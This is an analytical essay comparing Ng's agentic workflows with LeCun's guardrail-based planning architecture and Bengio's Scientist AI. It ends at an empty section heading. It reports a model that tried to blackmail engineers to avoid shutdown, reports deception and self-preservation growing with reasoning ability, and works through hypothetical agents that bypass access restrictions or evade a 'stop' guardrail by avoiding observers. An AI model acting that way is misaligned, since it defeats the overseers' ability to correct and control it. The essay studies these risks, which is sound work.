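METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long skilled people need for it. GPT-4 has a time horizon of about four minutes. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

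The 27 hours are how long the work would take a person, not how long a model can work unsupervised. The model may need far less time, and it fails half the time on tasks of that length. The time horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In February 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, a horizon of fourteen and a half hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success, which would be closer to what a business wants, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

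In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it casts less doubt on the recent gains, because difficulty rises steadily with length above half an hour.

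The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. METR asked the models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As with the retry calculation, progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer.

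Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares METR time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A gap that large is a strong reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of task a model can handle in an office. But a system that handles tasks even a small fraction that long has to choose many steps in a row without asking anyone, which puts it well beyond the fixed loops in Ng's first letter.

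### Who picks the next step?

Ng described an ordinary business workflow in a 2025 on-stage conversation with Harrison Chase of LangChain, transcribed in *State of Agents with Andrew Ng*. An employee looks at a form on a website, does a web search, and checks a database to see whether the customer is someone the company shouldn't sell to.

A developer can automate this with a script. The company sets the goal, and the developer writes down the steps: read the form, search for the name, check the database, approve or reject. The model does the parts that involve language, such as interpreting a messy web page, and the work stops when the script ends. Adding a reflection loop, in which the model criticises and rewrites its findings three times, changes little because the developer has still chosen the steps and the stopping point.

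The developer can then loosen the script a little at a time. If the loop ends when the model rates the result as good enough, instead of after three rounds, the model decides when to stop. If the model is allowed to search again whenever a search returns too little, it also decides some of the steps. Eventually the developer can delete the script and leave only a list of tools and an instruction to find out whether the company may sell to this customer. The company still sets the goal, but the model decides which steps to take and when the task is finished.

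A scripted loop becomes an open-ended agent when the program no longer dictates the next step. If a database denies access, a script reports an error and waits for a person, while an agent may look for the information elsewhere, as Ng's research agent did when its web search failed. The company wants this if the database was only overloaded. But if the database denied access because the agent wasn't authorized to see those records, the agent has worked around a safeguard. Both cases involve the same skill, so the agent has to distinguish a technical fault from a deliberate restriction.

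Ng's story is a small, benign example of what worried Russell about the coffee robot. The agent did nothing wrong, since Ng had given it the Wikipedia tool and consulting an encyclopedia is safe.

By 10 April 2024, three weeks after his first letter on agentic workflows, Ng was recommending that models choose their own steps, and he was delighted when one made a choice he hadn't foreseen. He never recommends a system that chooses its own goals in these letters and talks.

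### "A little bit of autonomy or a lot"

In June 2024, Ng explained in *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong* why he preferred the adjective "agentic" to the noun "agent". He thought arguing over which systems counted as true agents was a waste of time, and proposed that systems could be agentic to different degrees. These ranged from prompting a model once, which he said was clearly not an agent, to an autonomous system that takes high-level instructions, plans, uses tools and works through many steps. He welcomed everything in between to what he called "this growing movement", and encouraged newcomers to start with simple workflows and make them more sophisticated.

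The word "agentic" caught on, partly through Ng's efforts, and he said that by mid-2024 marketers were applying it to everything. He was right that a yes-or-no definition would have excluded a lot of useful work. But the broad term makes risk harder to judge because it doesn't clearly separate systems that choose their own next step from those that follow fixed steps. It covers both a script that proofreads a letter three times and a system that can choose how to get into a database.

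By 2025, Ng was applying the idea to systems with any degree of autonomy. He told Chase that a system could have "a little bit of autonomy or a lot of autonomy, it's all fine". He was talking about what to call such systems, so it would be unfair to read this as a view on safety. In the same conversation, he said that most of the business opportunities he saw were fairly linear workflows with an occasional branch. VentureBeat's *From Models to Agentic Systems* (2025), which announced another of his appearances that year, describes him arguing for "systems of autonomous agents" that plan, use tools, review their own performance and collaborate. Ng was therefore promoting both simple workflows and highly autonomous systems, and his venture studio, AI Fund, starts companies that use these methods.

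His 2025 online course, Agentic AI, teaches the same four patterns. The course page, *Build agentic design patterns*, defines the subject as software that uses language models for "some or all of the steps" in a complex task, which again does not specify how much autonomy the software has. Students build a research agent that searches for information and writes a report. Bunescu, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, uses slides from the course in his own lectures, including three on degrees of autonomy.

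The course emphasizes control more than the 2024 letters did. In *Check Out Our Course on How to Build AI Agents!*, Ng says the best predictor of whether someone can build agents well is a disciplined use of "evals", which are repeatable tests of how a system performs. He also tells developers to keep traces, or records of what the agent did at each step, so they can find the step that fails. These habits are sensible and would help someone notice a misbehaving agent, but Ng recommends them mainly to make products work. An eval finds the failures that a developer thought to test for, and the agent at Ng's demonstration did something he hadn't thought of.

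In April 2026, Ng told an interviewer from Bain, a consulting firm that has a partnership with him, that AI had become more autonomous over the previous year or two. Bain's *Winning in the Agentic Era* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers could now "rip out a lot of the scaffolding" and let AI do more with less careful steering by people. Scaffolding is the code around a model that controls what it does next. Removing it moves developers from the scripted check of a customer's name towards the open-ended one, and Ng presented this as good news because it makes agents cheaper to build.

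### Did Ng contradict himself?

Ng's joke about Mars was a claim about timing, not a claim that software would never plan a web search or choose between tools, so the agents he promoted from 2024 don't contradict it.

They do weaken the reasons he gave for it. In 2016 he pointed to the shortage of labelled data, but language models get most of their ability by predicting the next piece of text in enormous unlabelled collections. The breakthrough he had hoped for had largely arrived by the time he wrote about agents. According to Video Highlight's summary of the Sequoia talk, he presented agent workflows as a step on the long journey towards artificial general intelligence. In 2018 he had seen no specific progress towards it.

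Ng dropped his old timing estimate without replacing it. His public letters of 2023 no longer mentioned centuries, and he didn't explain the change in the letters that launched his campaign for agents. This is a milder fault than inconsistency, since it's consistent to change an estimate when the evidence changes. METR's figures don't prove that a takeover is near, but they make "hundreds of years" much harder to defend than it was in 2015.

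Ng's version of the no-drives claim was that intelligence and sentience are different. Agentic workflows are consistent with that too. An agent revises a draft because it is programmed to, and we don't need ambition or fear of failure to explain why it does so. If anything, Ng's work supports the distinction, because his agents are useful without showing any sign of an inner life.

But the distinction doesn't rebut the argument about instrumental goals, as his own demonstration showed. When the web search failed on stage, the agent needed only a task and a choice of tools, not a feeling of frustration, to look for another way to proceed.

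Ng's defenders can reasonably say that promoting agentic workflows is consistent with dismissing fears of an AI takeover, because the workflows are much more limited than the machines in takeover stories. Those machines have lasting goals, run indefinitely and can reach almost anything, while a typical workflow of his checks a form and then stops. A person chose its goal, a developer chose its tools, and it has no further goal once the task is done. If it goes wrong, someone can read the trace and change the code.

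The comparison works well for the fixed loops and still describes much of what businesses use, but it works less well for planning. The same engineers often build both kinds of system with the same models, and a developer can turn a fixed loop into a system that plans by removing instructions. Developers have a steady incentive to do so, since every step that needs a person's approval takes time. Ng advised people to start simple and add sophistication, and two years later he was pleased that developers could leave more to the model. People could build the machine from the takeover stories without ever deciding to, if they keep accepting slightly longer tasks and slightly wider access because each increase proves useful.

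Ng can't rely on the difference between workflows and agents to separate his work from the risk, because he has promoted the whole range from one to the other and encouraged people to move along it. This doesn't show that moving toward agents ends in catastrophe. Longer tasks don't by themselves give a system lasting goals of its own, and developers can still require approval for important actions.

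Ng didn't contradict his earlier views on agency, mostly because he had said so little about it. His earlier remarks were about timelines and sentience, and they don't rule out a machine that chooses its own steps. His current view is closer to the design claim. "Humans will always control AI", he told Bain, and he called the fear of losing control overhyped. He compared AI to an aeroplane, which no pilot can control perfectly in the wind but which people board without much worry. With the right engineering, he said, people can control AI "well enough for most applications".

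This position is more substantial than the joke about Mars because people can test it against how agents behave. The word "most" leaves room for applications where control isn't good enough, and those may be the ones that matter. Ng's own demonstration also shows a weakness in the comparison with aeroplanes. Wind pushes an aeroplane about at random, and engineers can design for the strongest gusts they expect. But an agent may do something its developer didn't expect because it helps finish the task, and a more capable agent will find more unexpected ways to finish it.

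## How is LeCun's objective-driven architecture meant to work?

While Ng relies on developers to control an agent from outside, by choosing its tools and testing what it does, LeCun wants to build the control into how the machine chooses its actions. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the design at length. LeCun called it a position paper rather than a technical one. He credited other people with almost all of the ideas and presented his own contribution mainly as a way of fitting them together.

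LeCun starts from the observation that machines learn much more slowly than people. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly, while a teenager can foresee this and learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun attributes the difference to the teenager's good world model, which predicts the state that will follow from a given state and action. A machine with a good world model could simulate a dangerous action without ever having to perform it. LeCun therefore treats planning as part of how to make AI safe, whereas in Russell's story of the coffee robot, planning is the source of the danger.

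### The six modules

| Module | What it does | In a robot that fetches coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | Locates the cup, the doors and the people |
| World model | Predicts the state that would follow from an action | Predicts whether the coffee spills if the robot turns quickly |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and improves them | Tries out different routes |
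| Cost | Gives each state a score, where lower is better | Penalises spills, collisions and undelivered coffee |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and what they cost | Keeps a record of where the robot went and how it turned out |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes perception look for cups instead of laundry |

The cost module matters most for safety. It outputs a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort", and the agent acts to keep this number low over time. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, scores the current state and cannot be changed by learning. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost.

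To train the critic, the system takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost some time later, and adjusts the critic until its prediction is close to that cost. For example, a critic might learn to predict a high cost when a robot is low on battery and two floors from its charger, even though nothing is wrong yet. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the design, the intrinsic cost stands for basic needs such as hunger, and changes in the critic stand for the influence of culture, norms and other people.

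The configurator is supposed to break a complex task into smaller ones, but LeCun does not specify how. He calls it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal.

### One planning cycle

Suppose the robot's owner asks for coffee in her study. The configurator prepares the other modules, and perception turns the camera images into a compact description of where everything is. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as picking up the cup, turning left and going down the hallway. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses each prediction to make the next until the plan ends. The cost module scores the predicted states, and the actor changes the plan to lower the total. The system repeats the simulation until it finds a low-cost plan.

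The actor can work out how to improve its plan instead of changing it at random. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, each module can compute how a change in its input would affect an objective and pass that information back to the modules before it. The actor can therefore find out whether, for example, turning a little later would lower the cost. Where this doesn't work, such as when the choice is between two doors, the system can use older search methods that compare separate options.

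The robot moves only after it has a plan, and it performs only the first action or the first few. It then looks again, stores what happened and makes a new plan from the new state, so it may still complete the errand if a door closes in the meantime. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs mainly in that the machine learns its model of the world from data.

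Planning like this is slow and uses the whole system, so LeCun adds a faster mode for familiar tasks. The system trains another network, called a policy, to copy the actions that planning produced. The policy then goes straight from the current state to an action without using the world model or the cost. Any protection the cost gives during planning carries over only through the examples the policy copied, so safety in this mode is a trained tendency, which is what LeCun objects to in language models.

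For long tasks, the system is designed to plan at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level measures the distance to Paris and sets getting to an airport as the first step. The distance to the airport then becomes the objective for the level below, which selects a taxi. A lower level plans how to get down to the street and hail one.

Getting to the airport is an instrumental goal, since people usually go there to travel somewhere else. A machine that plans this way will constantly produce instrumental goals, and LeCun relies on guardrails at every level to keep them harmless.

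### The planning formula

LeCun's lectures show the calculation as a diagram. Written out as a formula, it tells the machine to choose the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that minimise

C(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

- s₀ is the current state, as perception describes it, and sₜ is the predicted state after t steps.
- aₜ is the action that takes the system from state sₜ to the next state, and n is the number of steps in the plan.
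- Pred is the world model, which takes a state and an action and gives a prediction of the next state.
- C is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal.
- G is the guardrail cost, which adds up the penalties from all the safety terms for one predicted state.

This description follows the version in LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, where the task cost applies to the end of the plan and the guardrail costs apply to the "entire state trajectory".

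Suppose the coffee robot's C is 0 if the coffee reaches the study and 10 if it doesn't, and the guardrail G adds 4 if the robot carries hot coffee past a toddler playing in the hallway. C + G is then 0 + 4 = 4 for the hallway route, 0 for a longer route through the dining room, and 10 for staying in the kitchen. The robot minimizes this sum, so it takes the longer route. If the guardrail applied only to the final state, the sum would be 0 for both routes, because the toddler is nowhere near the study, and nothing would steer the robot away from the hallway.

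Suppose the dining room is locked. The hallway plan scores 4 and staying put scores 10. The planner picks the lower score, so the robot carries hot coffee past the toddler. The guardrail is still in place, but the value of delivering the coffee outweighs it. To make the guardrail a strict limit, the designer must either set its penalty higher than anything the task could be worth or have the planner reject every plan that incurs it. LeCun's lectures describe guardrails as terms to minimise, which fits a penalty, but in 2026 he wrote that the system "*must* abide by" them, which fits only a strict limit. His claim that the machine cannot break its rules can hold only if the guardrails are strict limits.

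The formula also leaves out uncertainty. The toddler might or might not run into the dining room, and a good world model should predict both possibilities. In LeCun's slides, the machine can plan for either the average case or the worst case. If there is a 1% chance of meeting the toddler, the average-case planner adds 0.04 to the cost of the dining-room route and takes it anyway. The worst-case planner adds the full 4, and under a strict limit it would stay in the kitchen. Worst-case planning is safer, but a robot that avoids every conceivable accident will rarely deliver the coffee.

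### From built-in drives to guardrails

The fixed part of the cost was not mainly about safety in 2022. LeCun wrote the total cost of a state as the intrinsic cost plus the critic's prediction, and built up the intrinsic cost from many terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Each term is a separate drive, and each u is a weight that sets how much that drive counts at the moment. LeCun's examples include "pain" from too much force, "hunger" when energy runs low, and instinctive fears of dangerous heat or chemicals. Other drives would make a robot curious, make it enjoy company and praise, or make it find people's pain unpleasant. He thought such machines would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions.

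This list fits poorly with LeCun's 2015 statement to the BBC that there was no reason to give robots humanlike drives. He did not propose a drive to dominate, and a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already has something like hunger. But this design deliberately gives the machine a slight drive to preserve itself, which makes his earlier claim less reassuring.

LeCun's 2022 discussion of the configurator mentions "safety guardrails" as one kind of intrinsic cost. In *Objective-Driven AI*, an MIT lecture given before the Harvard one of the same title, LeCun (2023) separated a "task objective", which measures the distance to the goal, from a "guardrail objective", which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The lecture still includes the intrinsic cost, with "hard-wired drives" listed on a later slide. The new name is close to "safeguard", which he called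 the fixed term in his January 2017 slides.

"Hardwired" has a slightly different meaning in each version. In 2022 it meant that neither learning nor anyone outside could alter the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the agent might drift towards bad behaviour. But the configurator could still change the weights, and setting a safety term's weight to zero would leave the term intact but without effect. LeCun partly recognised this danger, warning that complex adjustments could make the agent's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He suggested allowing only simple changes to the weights, but these could still include setting one to zero. In his 2023 and 2024 lectures, he calls the guardrail terms themselves immutable but doesn't explain whether this includes their weights.

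In both versions, engineers "hardwire" what counts as a bad state, and the machine works out how to avoid it, so they don't have to write out the behaviour in advance. LeCun argues that this is easier than programming a complete behaviour and copes better with surprises. For example, a penalty for collisions works in any house, even one with no kitchen door, where a rule to stop at that door would be useless.

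The word probably can't mean that a guardrail contains nothing learned, either. LeCun's examples include a guardrail against toxic language, and nobody knows how to write a formula for toxicity, so somebody would presumably train a detector on examples and then freeze it. Even a simple penalty for hitting people depends on perception to locate them, which the machine learns from data. LeCun listed learning such cost functions among the problems still to solve, and the blog post *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* objects mainly to the design of the intrinsic cost.

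In 2019, LeCun told Russell that objectives must be open to change, but three years later he wanted the intrinsic cost closed to "external modifications". These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible if the guardrails are fixed for the machine and its designers can replace them between versions. This is probably what he means, since in 2024 he expected to solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what people want) through trial and error in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. He compared writing objectives to making laws, which legislators often amend, so the comparison supports revisable guardrails better than permanent ones.

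### Why LeCun thinks language models are unsafe

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a short calculation, which appears in both lectures. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 90% of the time, but one of 5,000 tokens is correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that these models were "doomed" without a major redesign.

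The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors occur at a constant rate and a model can never correct them. The revision loops that Ng promotes let models correct errors. If both conditions held, the long software tasks on which METR now tests models would be almost impossible for them. The argument has proved a poor forecast of what language models can do.

His argument about fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a model more helpful or less harmful, has held up better. In a conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he pointed out that people can ask an endless range of questions. Developers can train a model on the common ones, but there will always be a "long tail" of prompts it wasn't trained on. He was talking about nonsense answers, though the same reasoning applies to harmful ones. If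 training cuts harmful replies to one in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day will still give a thousand harmful replies daily.

Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to do something, and it works less reliably on requests unlike those in training. A planner with fixed objectives checks the predicted result of each action it considers and rejects any that would break a strict guardrail, however strange the request. LeCun therefore claims that his systems would be safe "by construction". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the level of risk to that of aeroplanes, as Ng does.

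The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models, because millions of people have tried to break them, while hardly anyone has had the chance to attack LeCun's design. The guarantee also covers only what the world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is harmless, the planner will accept the action even though every guardrail is working. In both lectures, LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models as an open problem.

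LeCun has also sketched a chatbot based on this architecture. It would plan its answer as an abstract representation, with guardrail objectives for factuality, toxicity and style, and a language model would then turn the plan into words. He thought this would remove the need for fine-tuning from human feedback. But because a language model would still choose the words, the guarantee would apply to the planned answer and not necessarily to the text the user reads.

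Other developers have moved some way towards LeCun's design. He told Manyika that in some systems, a language model generates many candidate answers and a separate network rates them and picks the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". He considers this a primitive form of search because it works on strings of tokens instead of abstract states. Still, a system that generates possible actions and rejects those that fail a safety check roughly resembles his design, though it lacks a good prediction of what each action would do.

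### Should AI have goals at all?

LeCun's sharpest disagreement on this point is with Bengio. In a post reproduced by the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun responded to remarks Bengio made at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. According to LeCun, Bengio called for AI systems that make predictions without any goal, because he feared that goals would give them dangerous drives and desires. LeCun says Bengio wanted to model AI systems on an idealised human scientist.

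LeCun wrote that he disagreed "with the whole premise", because he didn't think any system could do anything useful without an objective. He and Bengio agreed that language models are unsafe. LeCun thought this was because the models have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. His recommendation was "the exact opposite" of Bengio's: build systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, subject to guardrails.

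LeCun's claim about usefulness is too strong. A weather forecasting program is useful without aiming for any particular weather. Its developers trained or tuned it to be accurate, which is an objective of a kind, but not one it pursues by changing the weather. LeCun is right about systems that act, because a machine that controls a robot arm needs some way to choose between movements.

Bengio's research programme, Scientist AI, depends on this difference between predicting and acting. He wants to train a predictor that gives well-founded probabilities and has no preference about what happens. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome.

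One obstacle is that human text mixes facts with lies, boasts and sales talk, so a model that imitates it learns what people would say, which may not be true. Bengio proposes rewriting the training data so that verified facts take one form and people's claims take another. "The bridge is safe" and "the contractor said that the bridge is safe" would then be different kinds of sentence, and users could ask whether the bridge is safe without getting the contractor's answer. Bengio expects that such a model might withhold information but would not lie.

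He told Fortune (2026) that systems that optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives, learn to mislead users, or resist shutdown. Fortune cited tests in which Anthropic's model Claude tried, in some scenarios, to blackmail the engineers who were about to shut it down. LeCun's diagnosis of language models suggests instead that the model was copying what people do in stories and emails when threatened.

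Both explanations may be partly right. But in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Bengio noted that researchers observe more deception and self-preservation as models get better at reasoning and planning. This is hard to explain by imitation alone, because developers improve reasoning largely by rewarding models for correct results, not just by giving them more human text to copy.

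Bengio's position is also less absolute than LeCun's summary of it. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he conceded that he could have explained it better. He had mostly emphasized predictors without hidden goals, while companies are building agents that have goals, so people reasonably asked how his work would help. He answered that a predictor can strengthen the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust. Later, developers could use a trusted predictor as the basis for an agent. Fortune similarly describes an "honest" core with more capable systems on top of it, which people could audit and constrain.

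The two designs are more alike than the argument makes them seem. Like Bengio's predictor, the world model in LeCun's formula, Pred, has no goals. It learns to predict, and all the preferences are in C and G. Bengio's monitor would take another system's proposed action, predict its outcome, and block it if the risk of harm is too high. This is close to computing G for the predicted state. The main difference is that LeCun also gives the machine a task cost and lets it search for actions, while Bengio wants people to trust the predictor before anyone builds that part.

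LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether a machine that searches for ways to reach a goal will have only the goals its designers wrote down. LeCun thinks his architecture ensures that it will. This is plausible for a planner that only minimises a fixed formula, and it is an advantage over language models, whose goals, if they have any, nobody can inspect. It is less certain for the whole design, because training also shapes the critic, the configurator and the fast policy, which all influence what the machine does. Bengio's fear about hidden goals applies to those parts.

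### What LeCun and his colleagues have built

Most of the work so far has gone into the world model. LeCun's favoured method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns video into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, and makes its predictions in that representation. A system that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel wastes computation on those details. LeCun compares JEPA's approach to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

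The encoder, which produces the representation, and the predictor learn together, so the system can make perfect predictions without learning anything. This happens if the encoder gives the same output for every video, because the predictor is then always right. LeCun calls this "collapse". To prevent it, he trains the system to keep as much information in the representation as it can while also keeping its prediction errors small.

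In March 2024, LeCun was still describing his work on planning at several levels as training on "toy planning problems". In June 2025, his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which used a learned world model to plan the movements of real robot arms. The researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, without information about anyone's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arms' movements, so that the predictor learned what each movement leads to.

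A person gives the robot a task by showing it a picture of the result. The encoder turns the picture and the current camera view into representations. The planner then samples many possible sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and selects those whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The arm makes the first movement, and the process starts again. The researchers tried this in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The robot succeeded in 65% to 80% of its attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Planning took about 16 seconds per movement, compared with about four minutes with a model that generates video.

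These results are good evidence that a machine can learn a world model mostly by watching and then plan with it. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the 2022 design. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also gave the robot pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the object, so people were doing the configurator's job of dividing the task into smaller ones. LeCun had left that problem unsolved three years earlier.

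V-JEPA 2 also has no guardrail objective. Its planner minimises the distance between the predicted state and the goal picture. This distance is C in the formula, and there is no G. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the model had seen few larger ones. The limit would apply equally to a movement towards a cup or towards someone's hand.

Work on planning with such models has continued in 2026, and *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (September 2026) cites several examples. One is LeWorldModel, by Lucas Maes, LeCun and three colleagues, which trains the encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels, and aims to keep that training stable. The title of another, *Predictive but not plannable*, points to the problem that a world model can do well on ordinary data and still mislead a planner. The planner searches for the action that scores best, and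 may find an unusual one that the model gets wrong. A further paper is about amortising planning, or training a system to produce good actions without a full search each time. That would make robots faster, but it is also a step towards the quick mode in which the machine no longer checks its guardrails before it acts.

These projects address how to learn a world model and how to search it efficiently. None is known to have tested a guardrail objective of the kind LeCun described in his lectures. His claim that the architecture is safe by construction is therefore still based on its design, and the robot results neither support nor weaken it.

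LeCun is now pursuing the programme at AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) describes a company headquartered in Paris and focused on world models. According to Language Log, he was already using the phrase "Advanced Machine Intelligence" at Meta, and pronounced the initials like the French word for "friend". In his Harvard lecture, he used the phrase to mean systems that learn how the world works from their senses, have a lasting memory, plan actions to fulfil an objective, and are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

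So far he has worked mostly on the first of these aims. He told Manyika that he was devoting all his efforts to systems that find abstract representations and make predictions in them, which is work on Pred rather than G.

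## Would hardwired guardrails make such a system safe?

LeCun's claim that his systems would be safe by construction depends mainly on G, the guardrail cost in his planning formula. If G scores a dangerous state as acceptable, nothing else in the design is meant to stop the machine from bringing it about.

### What LeCun wants to build in

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people could not expect to stay dominant over machines much smarter than themselves, because the machines would find ways around the safeguards. He wanted developers to build in something like a maternal instinct, because the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

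LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own design. midian182's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that LeCun named two guardrails as essential, submission to humans and empathy, and said that a machine would also need many simple, low-level ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. The two men still disagree about submission. Hinton thinks that keeping machines subservient will fail, so he wants them to care about people, while LeCun wants both submission and empathy.

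His case is strongest for requests unlike those in language models' training, where the models are weakest. In his design, a user's words can change the task but not the guardrails. In a discussion transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said that such a system's reasoning would "guarantee" that its output satisfies the guardrails, and that nobody could jailbreak it by changing the prompt. The general idea goes back at least to 1994, when Oren Etzioni worked on safety constraints for software agents.

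A separate guardrail would also be easier for engineers to work on, because they could test it on its own and see which term blocked a plan. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, criticizes the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. But even he thinks it matters that the world model and the critic are separate parts with known functions, because this gives researchers more ways to intervene.

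LeCun compares guardrails to animal instincts. Evolution hardwired parents to protect their young, and he noted that the instinct spills over to helpless or cute animals of other species, even some that people might otherwise eat. A built-in drive can make a strong, clever animal gentle with a weak one. But these drives are crude because they respond to the signs of a baby, whether or not it is the animal's own. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests, where the foster parents feed a chick that has pushed their own young out of the nest.

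His comparison with laws has a similar weakness. A judge can rule against a company that obeys the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. A planner picks the plan with the lowest score, and no judge reviews the choice. However, laws mostly punish people afterwards, while a guardrail is supposed to stop the machine beforehand.

### Two plans

Suppose a machine has two ways of doing a job. Plan A is quick, with a task penalty of 1, but has a true harm score of 0.5. Plan B is slow, with a task penalty of 4, and harms nobody. The machine's planner can multiply the predicted harm by a guardrail weight and add it to the task penalty, or it can reject any plan whose predicted harm exceeds a strict limit. Either way, it picks the remaining plan with the lowest score.

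| Guardrail | Predicted harm of A | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 | 0.5 (correct) | 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 | A |
| Weight of 10 | 0.5 (correct) | 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 | 4 | B |
| Weight of 10 | 0.05 (too low) | 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 | 4 | A |
| Strict limit of 0.1 | 0.5 (correct) | Rejected | 4 | B |
| Strict limit of 0.1 | 0.05 (too low) | 1 | 4 | A |

With a weight of 2, the machine does the harmful thing even though every part works as designed, because the time saved outweighs the penalty. The weight has to be above 6 for the machine to choose B, the safe plan. If the safe plan took 40 units of time instead of 4, the weight would have to be above 78. A designer who knew the plans in advance could calculate this, but people want planners precisely for situations nobody has worked out in advance.

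A strict limit solves that problem, but it doesn't help when the world model predicts a harm of 0.05 and the true value is 0.5. A designer using weights could try to allow for such errors, but B would be chosen only if the weight were above 60, and the machine would then also reject good plans because of tiny, mistaken predictions of harm.

All of these figures depend on somebody having defined the harm. If plan A does a kind of damage that no guardrail measures, its harm score is 0 and its total is 1, whatever the weight.

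"Submission to humans" shows how hard the definition can be. A designer might add a large penalty to any state in which a person has said "stop" and the robot is still moving. The robot can avoid the penalty by stopping or by taking a route where nobody will see it and object. If stopping means failing at the task, the second option scores better. The designer could penalise avoiding people, but some routes are empty for innocent reasons. She wants to penalise the robot for preventing an order that someone would have given, but a camera can't record an order that was never given. The force field around the off switch, which Zador suggested in the 2019 debate, raises the same difficulty.

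The guardrail also needs a rule about which humans to obey, and it can clash with empathy, for example when one person orders the robot to hurt another.

### Why searching makes errors worse

A planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best score, which makes an underestimate like the one for plan A much more likely than bad luck alone would.

Suppose the world model badly underestimates the harm of one harmful plan in a thousand, and every harmful plan is quicker than every safe one. The chance that at least one harmful plan gets past the guardrail is 0.1% if the planner considers one such plan, about 10% if it considers 100, 63% if it considers 1,000, and nearly 100% if it considers 10,000. LeCun's argument that language models are doomed uses the same arithmetic, with tokens in place of harmful plans.

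The calculation is as rough as before, because it assumes that errors are independent, and a real model's errors tend to cluster in certain situations. LeCun's machine also reassesses the situation after every step or two, so it can abandon a plan that is turning out badly. That helps with harm that builds up slowly, but not with sudden harm, such as from a knife that is already moving.

A guardrail is also less reliable the more it gets in the way of the task, because the machine then gains more by ignoring it. If plan B had scored 1 instead of 4 (lower is better), it would have beaten the harmful plan's 1.5 even with the underestimate.

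### Byrnes's critique

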